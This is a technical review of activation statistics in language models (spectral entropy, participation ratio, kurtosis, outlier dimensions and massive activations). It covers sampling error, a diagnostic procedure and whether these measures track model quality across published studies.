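Here aₜ is the vector of all activations on token t, and μ is the average vector. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ of this matrix give the variance along n perpendicular directions. Dividing λᵢ by the sum of all n eigenvalues gives its share pᵢ of the total variance.

The NerVE method of Jha and Reagen summarizes these shares with three measures:

spectral entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

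participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

early eigenvalue enrichment = (2/n) Σₖ (p₁ + … + pₖ − k/n)

Spectral entropy ranges from 0, when all the variance lies in one direction, to ln n, when every direction has the same variance. The participation ratio is an effective number of directions, from 1 to n. Early eigenvalue enrichment measures how quickly the largest eigenvalues add up to the total. It ranges from 0, when the eigenvalues are equal, to nearly 1, when a few directions have all the variance. NerVE also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare each direction's share of the variance before and after the nonlinearity.

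The three measures respond to different parts of the spectrum. If one eigenvalue is 900 and the other 999 are 1, the participation ratio is 4.4, the entropy is 4.3 and the enrichment is 0.47. If four eigenvalues are equal and the other 996 are zero, the participation ratio is similar, at 4, but the entropy falls to 1.4 and the enrichment rises to 0.996. The participation ratio gives little weight to the many small directions that hold about half the variance in the first case.

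A higher participation ratio does not always come with lower perplexity. Jha and Reagen trained small GPT-2 models without the usual normalization layers and constrained the feed-forward weights in different ways. One constraint raised the participation ratio above 600 but gave a worse perplexity (3.12) than another with a ratio of about 200 (3.00). Jha and Reagen therefore recommend reporting all the measures together. They also suggest using the participation ratio where total variance matters, because entropy ignores it. But the participation ratio is also insensitive to scale, so a study that needs the total variance should report it directly.

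An identity from He and colleagues links these measures to kurtosis. They form a matrix like the covariance matrix but without subtracting the mean. The sum of its squared entries splits into a diagonal part, which is proportional to RMS kurtosis, and an off-diagonal part, which comes from overlap between different neurons. For this matrix, it follows that

participation ratio ≤ n / RMS kurtosis

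The two sides are equal when the off-diagonal entries are zero. The gap between them measures how much the neurons duplicate one another, which averages over single neurons do not capture.

Rotating the axes also distinguishes the two kinds of measure. A rotation replaces each coordinate with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. In the outlier model of *From Attention to Activation*, a suitable rotation spreads the one large value evenly over every coordinate and lowers the kurtosis from about D to 3. Sathyanarayanan and Xu observed the same effect in real gated hidden activations, where a rotation that mixes all the neurons lowered excess kurtosis from 765 to −0.13 in Qwen3-8B and from 222 to −0.06 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-4B, rotating separate blocks of 512 neurons left an excess kurtosis of 5.9, while a full rotation brought it to zero.

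The eigenvalues don't change under rotation, so spectral measures suit the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. For neurons, this invariance is also a limitation, because a participation ratio near 1 could mean that one neuron dominates or that a thousand neurons vary together. Only a measure tied to individual neurons can distinguish the two.

Large outliers can also dominate the spectrum. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in models with very large middle-layer activations, only one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while models whose activations grew gradually had variance spread over hundreds of directions. An outlier neuron that has nearly the same large value on every token has little effect on the spectrum of a centred covariance matrix, because subtracting the mean removes that value, but it still produces high RMS kurtosis.

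### Sampling error

Estimating a fourth moment takes far more data than estimating a mean. For N independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of kurtosis is about √(24/N), or 0.05 for 10,000 draws. The error is much larger for heavy-tailed activations. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a true kurtosis of about 10,000. A recording of 50,000 tokens will contain five such activations on average, but the number will often be anywhere from two to nine. The estimated kurtosis is roughly 50,000 divided by that number, so it could be anywhere from about 5,600 to 25,000.

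The kurtosis of N values also can't exceed roughly N, so a neuron's kurtosis estimated from 500 tokens can't reach 10,000. The number of tokens therefore limits neuron kurtosis in the same way that the width limits token kurtosis.

The kurtosis estimate may stabilize slowly as more data is collected. Kaliaperumal models heavy-tailed activations with a distribution in which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than 1/t⁴. This distribution has an infinite fourth moment, so the sample kurtosis keeps growing with sample size. Real activations are bounded because normalization restricts the size of the layer's input, but a recording of practical size may contain no values near the bound.

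Spectral measures also depend on sample size. If n neurons are independent and equally variable, the true participation ratio is n, but the estimate from N tokens is about nN/(n + N). With as many tokens as neurons, the estimate is half the true value. The 500 passages in the protocol above contain roughly 350,000 tokens, so the estimate for a layer of 11,008 neurons would be about 3 percent too low.

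Jha and Reagen tested the effect of discarding tokens in GPT-2. Using a tenth of the tokens changed the participation ratio after the nonlinearity by 10 percent, and using half of them changed it by 30 percent. The error didn't shrink steadily as tokens were added, which suggests that a few tokens have a large influence. Before the nonlinearity, the errors stayed near 5 percent or below. Keeping all the tokens but calculating only the 512 largest eigenvalues produced errors above 50 percent after the nonlinearity.

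A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate depends on the particular text. The unit to resample is the passage rather than the token, because neighbouring tokens are about the same subject and are far from independent. For each passage and neuron, the researcher stores the sums of the first four powers of the activation. They then draw 500 passages with replacement, add up their sums and recalculate the kurtosis from the averages M₁ to M₄ of the four powers:

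kurtosis = (M₄ − 4M₁M₃ + 6M₁²M₂ − 3M₁⁴) / (M₂ − M₁²)²

Repeating this 2,000 times and taking the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval. For a model with 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, the stored sums take about 5.6 gigabytes. Token kurtosis and outlier concentration require only one average per passage.

A bootstrap interval computed by resampling texts is too narrow if the rarest strong activations never occurred in the recording, because resampling can't produce values that weren't recorded. It also reflects only the variation due to the choice of text. Sathyanarayanan and Xu note that their own bootstrap intervals leave out variation between random seeds and between models.

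Robust measures limit the influence of a few extreme values. Winsorizing, for example, replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) checked its participation ratios by winsorizing the five most variable coordinates of the residual stream at three standard deviations from their means and recalculating the ratios. The check was worthwhile because those five coordinates held 19 percent of the total variance on average, and between 4 and 31 percent in individual models.

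For neurons, a simple robust measure is the 99.9th percentile of the absolute activations divided by the 90th. It is about 2 for a normal distribution and higher for heavier tails, and it still works when half of the activations are zero. Computing it requires the sample of complete activation vectors. It can't replace kurtosis in a study of massive activations, because it doesn't depend on the size of the top 0.1 percent of values. But if a set of models ranks differently by kurtosis than by the percentile ratio, the kurtosis ranking may depend on a handful of activations in each model.

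## Finding out what a high value reflects

A neuron with an activation of 30 on every token contributes as much to a layer's fourth moment as one with an activation of 300 on one token in 10,000, because 30⁴ and 300⁴ / 10,000 both equal 810,000. The second neuron might respond only to chess notation, while the first adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text. If a better model has higher kurtosis, its neurons may have become more selective, or a few of them may have developed very large activations. Only the first explanation fits the argument that training improves predictions by making neurons more selective.

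### Selective units and narrow triggers

Much of the evidence that heavy tails go with recognizable content comes from directions in the residual stream. A direction gives each token a score, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the token's vector. The kurtosis of these scores over many tokens is the counterpart of neuron kurtosis. Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding by Huben and colleagues that features with higher kurtosis tend to get higher automated interpretability scores. An interpretability score typically measures how well a language model's description of a feature, based on the texts that activate it most, predicts the feature's activations.

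Liu and Han used independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method that searches for directions whose scores are as far from a normal distribution as possible. They applied it to a million residual-stream vectors at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They first scaled every vector to length 1 to limit the influence of massive activations. For each component, they took the passages with the strongest scores, typically about 20. They then gave the model only the last token of each passage, then the last two, and so on up to 11, stopping once the component was again among the 15 strongest at the last token. The average number of tokens needed is the component's effective receptive field.

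Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context. The Spearman correlation between kurtosis and the amount of context needed ranged from −0.41 to −0.50 in the three models, and four of the labeled components show the pattern.

| What the component responds to | Excess kurtosis | Tokens of context needed |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 298 | 1.0 |
| Scientific citations | 33 | 2.0 |
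| Talk about video-game tactics | 31 | 3.2 |
| A repetition of an earlier section header | 23 | 7.7 |

A component that responds to one word is easy to explain because the word appears in every top example. In "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", the "after" component scored −22.4. Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. A component that depends on a header many tokens earlier is harder to explain because readers can't identify the trigger from the target token and its neighbors.

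The correlation is moderate, and part of it may come from the method. ICA gives all components the same variance, so those with heavier tails have larger top scores. They can lose more of their score when the context is cut and still rank among the top 15. Liu and Han treat the link as correlational.

Similar evidence exists for feed-forward neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis) describes token detectors, neurons that respond to particular tokens and so should have high neuron kurtosis. Larger models have more token detectors, but also more dead neurons, which never activate. Dead neurons raise token kurtosis in the same way as the zeros recorded for unused experts, without any neuron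 becoming more selective.

### Goodfire's sparsity test

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested how much the strongest activations matter. According to inneratom-ai, loss rose 2.9 percent when they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, in every layer, and set the rest to zero.

If the activations were normally distributed, the strongest 320 would hold only about 38 percent of the total squared activation, so the test would have removed the other 62 percent. The small rise in loss suggests that the tails are much heavier than those of a normal distribution, or that weak activations have little effect on predictions even when they make up much of the total. The test can't separate these explanations because it measures loss, not the shape of the distribution.

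Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have the most influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that these strong activations are the easiest to describe. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, and accuracy might be lower if a description such as "Colorado" were tested against passages about Utah and Wyoming.

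All these results come from one mixture-of-experts model, and such models may be unusual. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that their sparsity pushes individual neurons toward single meanings. Some of the selectivity may also come from the router, which assigns tokens to experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself. In a follow-up on 23 models, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons a model needs varies widely.

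### Vocabulary kurtosis measures weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* calculates kurtosis from a neuron's output vector v and the vocabulary matrix U:

vocabulary kurtosis = kurtosis of the entries of vU, with one entry per token in the vocabulary

Vocabulary kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly raises or lowers the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest. To test whether a high value identifies neurons with a single meaning, the paper used "concept vectors", output vectors that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts. The median concept vector had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

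Vocabulary kurtosis rises early in OLMo-2-7B's training, most strongly around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers, which shows that training shapes the output vectors. But it describes weights, not activations. A neuron's output vector is the same for every text, so its vocabulary kurtosis doesn't indicate how often or how strongly the neuron fires. For example, a neuron that promotes only "the" could have high vocabulary kurtosis and be active on nearly every token.

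Vocabulary kurtosis can also be high merely because the vocabulary contains glitch tokens, which almost never occurred in training and have vectors of extreme length. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the search for directions with high vocabulary kurtosis often ended at these tokens until the known ones were excluded.

### Outlier dimensions that favor frequent tokens

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies units whose values are large on most inputs. These units are coordinates of the last layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. The vocabulary matrix turns that output into token scores.

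The researchers gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and recorded the vector from which each model predicts the next token. They ranked the absolute values of all coordinates on all passages and treated the top 1 percent as extreme. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if it was extreme on at least half of the passages. The models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

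Next they set either the outlier dimensions or all the others to zero. Accuracy here is the percentage of passages for which the model's top prediction was the correct next token.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
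| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent.

In the first five models, the outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens. With all other dimensions set to zero, OLMo 2 13B predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. Predicting frequent tokens is crude but sometimes correct, since "the" and "a" together were the right answer 7.5 percent of the time. Pythia-12B predicted 11,116 different tokens without its outlier dimensions, compared with 7,504 with them. Of the other three models, OPT-13B and Gemma 9B have outlier dimensions whose contributions nearly cancel out, while Stable LM 12B loses a lot of accuracy without its outlier dimensions but has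 no clearly favored token.

A model with a constant push toward "the" needs some way to predict other words. To find it, Macocco and colleagues split each token's score into two parts:

score(w) = Σ over outlier dimensions hᵢUᵢ(w) + Σ over other coordinates hᵢUᵢ(w)

Here h is the last-layer vector and Uᵢ(w) is the entry for coordinate i and token w in the vocabulary matrix. The outlier dimensions favored "the" even in contexts where another word fit better. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", they still added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when the model predicted "the" itself. An extra 5 points multiplies a token's odds by about 150. The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates raised its score by even more. The outlier dimensions therefore act like a constant boost to "the", which the remaining coordinates counteract when a rarer word fits the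 context better.

The last feed-forward layer helps produce these values. In Pythia-12B, the second-strongest output direction of its down projection has 43 unusually large coordinates, 25 of which are outlier dimensions. The weights and biases of the final normalization enlarge many of the same coordinates. Macocco and colleagues point to work by Stolfo and colleagues, who found that some feed-forward neurons in smaller models adjust the scores of frequent tokens. It is still unknown whether those neurons and the outlier dimensions belong to the same mechanism.

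The number of outlier dimensions was a poor guide to Pythia-12B's progress. It rose from 1 at training step 500 to 38 at step 4,000, while accuracy rose from 11.4 to 31.1 percent. By step 64,000, accuracy had reached 41.1 percent, but the number of outliers had fallen to 21. The finished model has 36 outlier dimensions.

### A diagnostic procedure

The following steps help identify the source of a high value. They use the per-neuron sums from the recording protocol above, with BOS and other special tokens kept separate.

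1. **List the units that carry the fourth moment.** Calculate each neuron's share of the layer's total and sort the neurons by it:

   shareᵢ = Σₜ aₜᵢ⁴ / Σⱼ Σₜ aₜⱼ⁴

One step is to count the neurons needed to reach 90 percent. Explaining token kurtosis, which weights every token equally, requires subtracting each token's mean activation and dividing the fourth powers of the differences by the square of that token's variance. Choosing the neurons on one half of the passages and doing the remaining steps on the other half keeps a chance extreme from deciding the result.

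2. **Check how often they fire.** Find the magnitude that only 1 percent of the layer's activations exceed, and count the tokens on which each listed neuron exceeds it. A neuron above the cutoff on more than half of the tokens meets the criterion that Macocco and colleagues used for outlier dimensions. In a recording of 350,000 tokens, the neuron that reaches 300 on one token in 10,000 would do so about 35 times. Check that these tokens come from several passages, since one odd document can produce them all.

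3. **Read the top inputs.** Look at the strongest examples separately for positive and negative activations, along with some from the middle of the range. Liu and Han also wrote prompts that should activate a component and near-copies that should not, which is a stricter test than reading examples. Compare positions too, because Voita and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to where a token is in the text.

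4. **Read the output tokens.** Multiply the neuron's output vector by the vocabulary matrix and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. If the activation is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when a prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its inputs look unrelated, and an automated description based on them did not mention John.

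5. **Recompute without them.** Drop the listed neurons from the recorded data and calculate the kurtosis again, then do the same with an equal number of random neurons. Useful reference values are 3 for normally distributed activations and about 9 for a gated layer with random weights. This step changes only the statistic. Removing units or extreme weights from the model itself is a causal test.

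The results usually fit one of four patterns.

| Neurons that carry the fourth moment | Tokens on which they are large | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| A few | Most tokens | Units that are always large |
| A few | Rare tokens with related content | A few very selective neurons |
| Many | Different tokens for each neuron | Selectivity across the layer |
| Many | The same few tokens | Special tokens or an unusual passage |

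Step 5 also separates two cases that pooled kurtosis could not distinguish in the constructed table of 1,000 neurons and 1,000 tokens. If one neuron has all the large values, dropping it brings the kurtosis back to 3. If a different neuron has a large value on each token, dropping any one neuron barely changes the kurtosis.

### Why interpretable neurons need not mean a better model

A neuron is easy to interpret if a short description predicts when it fires or what it adds to the output. A model made of such neurons can still perform its task badly. For example, a network could have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one neuron for each, which fires only on that token and promotes the tokens that most often come next. Only one neuron is active at a time, so token kurtosis is about 50,000, practically the maximum, and every neuron has a one-word description. But the network ignores everything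 before the current token, so it would predict text far worse than an ordinary language model.

Average kurtosis might even fall if a model improves mainly by gaining more components with long receptive fields. These components depend on distant context, which a model needs to follow an argument or keep track of a document's structure, and they tend to have lighter tails.

Plausible explanations aren't strong evidence of ability either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can check for this problem by running the diagnostic procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. Any pattern that also appears in that copy is weak evidence of ability.

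## Comparing models by outliers and kurtosis

No study appears to have measured kurtosis or outlier concentration in the feed-forward neurons of many models, in either late layers or all layers, and correlated the results with accuracy. Researchers have instead compared models by related quantities, such as the number of outlier dimensions or the size of the largest activation. Most of these comparisons use the residual stream, and their results conflict on whether better models have more extreme activations.

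### Outlier dimensions and perplexity

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to run large models with weights and activations rounded to 8 bits. Simple rounding worked for small models but failed for large ones, and they traced the failure to a few coordinates with very large values. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25 percent of the layers and at least 6 percent of the token positions.

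Dettmers and colleagues applied this criterion to ten models with up to 13 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, five models from Meta, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of token positions with outliers jumped from 35 to 75 percent. Both shares rose smoothly as perplexity on C4, a corpus of web text, improved. The number of outlier dimensions also rose steadily as perplexity improved, but it did not rise steadily with size. They concluded that perplexity, rather than size alone, determines when outliers spread.

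The evidence for this conclusion is thin. In Meta's five models, perplexity falls as size increases, from 25.65 at 125 million parameters to 12.45 at 13 billion, so only the other five models can separate size from perplexity. The sudden jump is between GPT-J, the only model with 6 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on different data. No model had more than seven outlier dimensions, so some of the ten must have had the same number, although the paper calls the increase in outliers "strictly monotonic".

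Dettmers and colleagues also left out the neurons' activations, which are the input to the second feed-forward matrix. They recorded the inputs to the attention layer and to the first feed-forward matrix, which can be distributed very differently from the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured an excess kurtosis of 4.45 at the input to W_gate and W_up and 222 at the input to W_down.

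Later experiments suggest that outliers depend on training choices. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) investigated why simple 8-bit rounding badly damages OPT-175B but does little harm to BLOOM-176B, a model of about the same size. They trained several 6-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same architecture, varying weight decay, dropout, gradient clipping and the 16-bit number format. Before rounding, all versions performed about equally well, except one with extreme dropout. After rounding, a model with a weight decay of 0.001 lost 1.36 percent of its performance, while one with a weight decay of 0.1 lost 0.09 percent. With the most robust settings, even a 52-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of a percent.

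Loss from rounding is an indirect sign of outliers, but Ahmadian and colleagues also examined the activations. They concluded that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not an inherent result of scale. Models of similar quality can therefore differ in their outliers, and the relation in *LLM.int8()* may hold only among models trained in similar ways.

### A repeat on newer models

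arb8020, a pseudonymous blogger, repeated the outlier count on seven mixture-of-experts models and five dense Qwen3 models, which have no separate experts. The criterion was the same, and the recordings again came from the normalized inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers. The sample was small, at 16 passages of 2,048 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages.

| Model | Perplexity | Outliers | Layers affected | Positions affected |
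|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.28 | 9,212 | 32.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.08 | 16,563 | 30.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.59 | 1,042 | 34.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.19 | 777 | 32.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.97 | 985 | 31.4% | 79.0% |

The share of layers stays near 30 percent at every size, with no jump around 6.7 billion parameters. arb8020 also saw no relation to perplexity, although the table is less clear about this. The Spearman correlation with perplexity is 0.20 for the share of layers, −0.70 for the share of positions and 0.80 for the number of outliers. The better Qwen3 models thus tend to have fewer outliers, which is the opposite of the result in *LLM.int8()*. With only five models, though, nothing short of a perfect rank order would be statistically significant.

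Judging by the counts, the criterion doesn't seem to transfer well. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 coordinates in its residual stream, so the 9,212 outliers must include the same coordinates many times, perhaps once for each passage. If so, more than half of the coordinates would still qualify in an average passage. A threshold of 6 picked out a handful of coordinates in the 2022 models, but magnitudes that large are not unusual in the smallest Qwen3 models.

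With so few mixture-of-experts models, any apparent trend depends heavily on which ones are included. In arb8020's first trial, with three models, the share of layers rose with the number of parameters active for each token, from 28 percent at 1.3 billion to 67 percent at 12 billion. With seven models the trend was much weaker, and arb8020 described the results as having basically no pattern. Against total parameters, the Spearman correlation is 0.43 for all seven models but 0.94 without GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models run with heavily rounded weights. arb8020 did not report perplexity for these models, so the results can't show whether the share of layers is related to performance.

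### A survey of maximum activations

The broadest comparison across recent models is the survey by Chen and colleagues, who measured the largest absolute activation in each model. Their main analysis covers 24 checkpoints from eight families: Qwen2.5, its vision-language version, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Ling-mini and GPT-OSS. They also measured three chat versions of Qwen2.5, for a total of 27 checkpoints.

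Every model processed the same 5,000 texts, which included mathematics, code, web pages, reference works, and writing in Chinese and several other languages. Most texts were cut off at 4,096 tokens. Together they contained about 19.5 million tokens, about 600 times as many as arb8020's sample.

Chen and colleagues recorded six kinds of tensor: the embeddings, the residual stream after each layer, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, the gate's pre-activations and the output of the final normalization. They did not record the gated hidden activation, so the survey does not directly measure the neurons' activations. In 22 of the 24 main checkpoints, the largest value was in the residual stream. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B, where it was in a feed-forward output, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, where it was in the output of the final normalization.

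A maximum can depend on a single unusual text, so Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement for four models on random subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 texts, five times each. The standard deviation across repeats was at most 10.1 percent of the mean for the smaller subsets and 8.2 percent for the larger ones. This sampling error is negligible compared with the differences between models, which span almost four orders of magnitude.

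Within most families, the maximum grows with size. It rises from 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 13,248 in the 7B model and 30,848 in the 32B model. In Gemma 2, however, the 9B model has a lower maximum than the 2B model. Differences between families are much larger. The maximum is 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B.

The maximum does not consistently rise or fall from one model generation to the next. At three sizes, it rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. It also rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, although only the Gemma 3 checkpoints are chat versions.

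Ling-mini's maximum grew with longer training across four checkpoints, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024, 9,600 and 10,240 after 20 trillion, an increase of about a third. Chat tuning had little effect on the two smaller Qwen2.5 models but lowered the maximum of the 32B model from 30,848 to 22,144, mostly by shrinking the peaks in late layers.

The largest architectural difference in maximum activation is between mixture-of-experts and dense models. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B has a maximum of 1,512, compared with 35,328 for the dense Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3.5, the dense model's maximum is 14 times that of the mixture-of-experts model. Chen and colleagues caution that two pairs of models can't show that routing is the cause.

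A lower maximum doesn't necessarily mean a lighter tail, because it may only reflect smaller activations overall. Chen and colleagues also report the median activation for the token with the extreme value, so readers can calculate the maximum-to-median ratio. The values below come from one representative layer per model, and that layer does not always contain the model's overall maximum.

| Model | Largest activation | Median for the same token | Ratio |
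|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,630 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,620 |
| Ling-mini, 5 trillion tokens | 7,648 | 3.59 | 2,130 |
| Ling-mini, 20 trillion tokens | 10,240 | 1.32 | 7,760 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,100 |
| Gemma-3-27B, chat version | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |

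The maximum activation in Qwen3-32B is 23 times that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but their ratios are nearly the same. In this pair, the mixture-of-experts model has smaller activations overall, but its largest one is about as large relative to the rest. The difference between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 also appears in the ratio, which is 20 times lower in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-8B.

### Capability or design

Some of these differences could reflect capability. The maximum activation tends to grow with model size within a family and with more training, both of which usually improve performance. But size and training time change together with capability here, so the survey doesn't show which of them matters.

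The comparisons between families and generations suggest that design explains the differences in maximum activation. Qwen models presumably improved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and again from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, but their maximum rose and then fell. Gemma-3-4B reaches 245,760, about seven times the maximum of Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports large maximum activations in versions of GPT-2 but small ones in the far more capable Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

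Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that design choices govern how massive activations emerge, and that one can therefore predict the process before training begins. If so, the activations can hold little information about how well training went, though they could still correlate with performance because design affects both.

Chen and colleagues do not report benchmark scores. Public leaderboard scores would not be an adequate substitute, because the survey mixes base models, chat versions and unfinished checkpoints, and a score for one version doesn't apply to another. A sound comparison would require running the benchmarks on the same 24 checkpoints.

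### The nearest tests

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* comes closest to correlating an activation measure with accuracy. It covers eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, five of them from the Qwen family, and three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro for knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard for multi-step reasoning and IFEval for following instructions. Its three measures are the participation ratio of the last layer's hidden states, their effective rank (the exponential of the spectral entropy) and the lowest average uncertainty the model reaches about the next token.

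All nine correlations between the measures and the benchmarks were negative, ranging from −0.75 to −0.32, so better models tended to concentrate their variance in fewer directions. But only one correlation was statistically significant, and it involved uncertainty rather than the shape of the activations. With eight models, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to reach the usual significance threshold. The paper uses each model's highest effective rank over several text lengths, and using the lowest instead reversed the order of the models.

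Macocco and colleagues published figures for eight other models, which allow a rough check of whether the number of outlier dimensions in the last layer tracks next-token accuracy. Each model comes from a different family, and all have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so size varies much less than in most comparisons. The Spearman correlation is 0.33 and the Pearson correlation is 0.12, neither of which is close to significant. A moderate relation could easily go undetected in so small a sample, but a strong one is unlikely.

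The only available comparison for feed-forward neurons combines two sources. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's excess kurtosis values rise from Qwen3-1.7B to the 4B and 8B models, while arb8020's perplexities for models of the same names fall. However, this pattern rests on only three models from one family, and kurtosis tends to rise with width anyway. Model family also matters, since Llama-3.2-3B has lower excess kurtosis than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

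The evidence is clearer for other activation measures. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* reports that models whose hidden vectors point in more varied directions have lower perplexity. The result holds across several model families, including LLaMA and Qwen, and for text from Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts. Dispersion is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors, which is 0 when all vectors point the same way and about 1 when they are unrelated.

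Outlier dimensions reduce this distance. If one coordinate holds a share f of every vector's squared length, always with the same sign, and the other coordinates are unrelated between vectors, the average distance is about 1 − f. A coordinate that holds half of the squared length on every token would therefore cut the distance to about 0.5. All else equal, the dispersion result would then imply that stronger outlier dimensions go with worse perplexity, the opposite of what Dettmers and colleagues found.

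One study has tested kurtosis itself against task performance, but within models rather than across them. Osman and colleagues correlated the first four moments of the activations with performance on three classification datasets, separately for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

### What a direct test would need

A study of weights shows that a much larger comparison is feasible. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a measure of weight matrices with average scores on five benchmarks for 48 models from 17 families. It sorted the columns of each matrix into 32 groups according to which output tokens they promote or suppress, replaced each column with its group's average, and measured how much of the original matrix was lost. Models that lost more scored higher, with a Spearman correlation of 0.904 for all matrices together and 0.756 for the feed-forward matrices alone. The first correlation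 stayed between 0.888 and 0.909 when any one family was left out.

Even this result may partly reflect model size. If the weights were random, 32 groups would lose a fraction of about 1 − 32/n of a matrix with n columns, which is 0.992 for 4,096 columns and 0.998 for 16,384. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the models, so even these small differences would rank wider models higher. Leaving out families doesn't remove this effect, because most families contain models of several widths.

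Two more studies used weights. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) related a measure of the final layer's weights to accuracy within the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 499 open models with 19 million to 70 billion parameters. If many of these models are tuned versions of the same base models, the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

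A test of neuron kurtosis would need about 14 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 with performance at the usual significance threshold. It would need about 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 for 0.3. Models from one developer are not independent, so the number of families matters more than the number of checkpoints. The eight families in Chen and colleagues' survey would be too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

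The models should also be close in size. One could compare a single base model with 7 to 9 billion parameters from each family, then repeat the test in a second group, such as models with 1 to 2 billion. Widths will still differ within a group, so the analysis should include outlier concentration or the effective number of neurons as well as kurtosis. Further statistical controls could account for the remaining differences in size.

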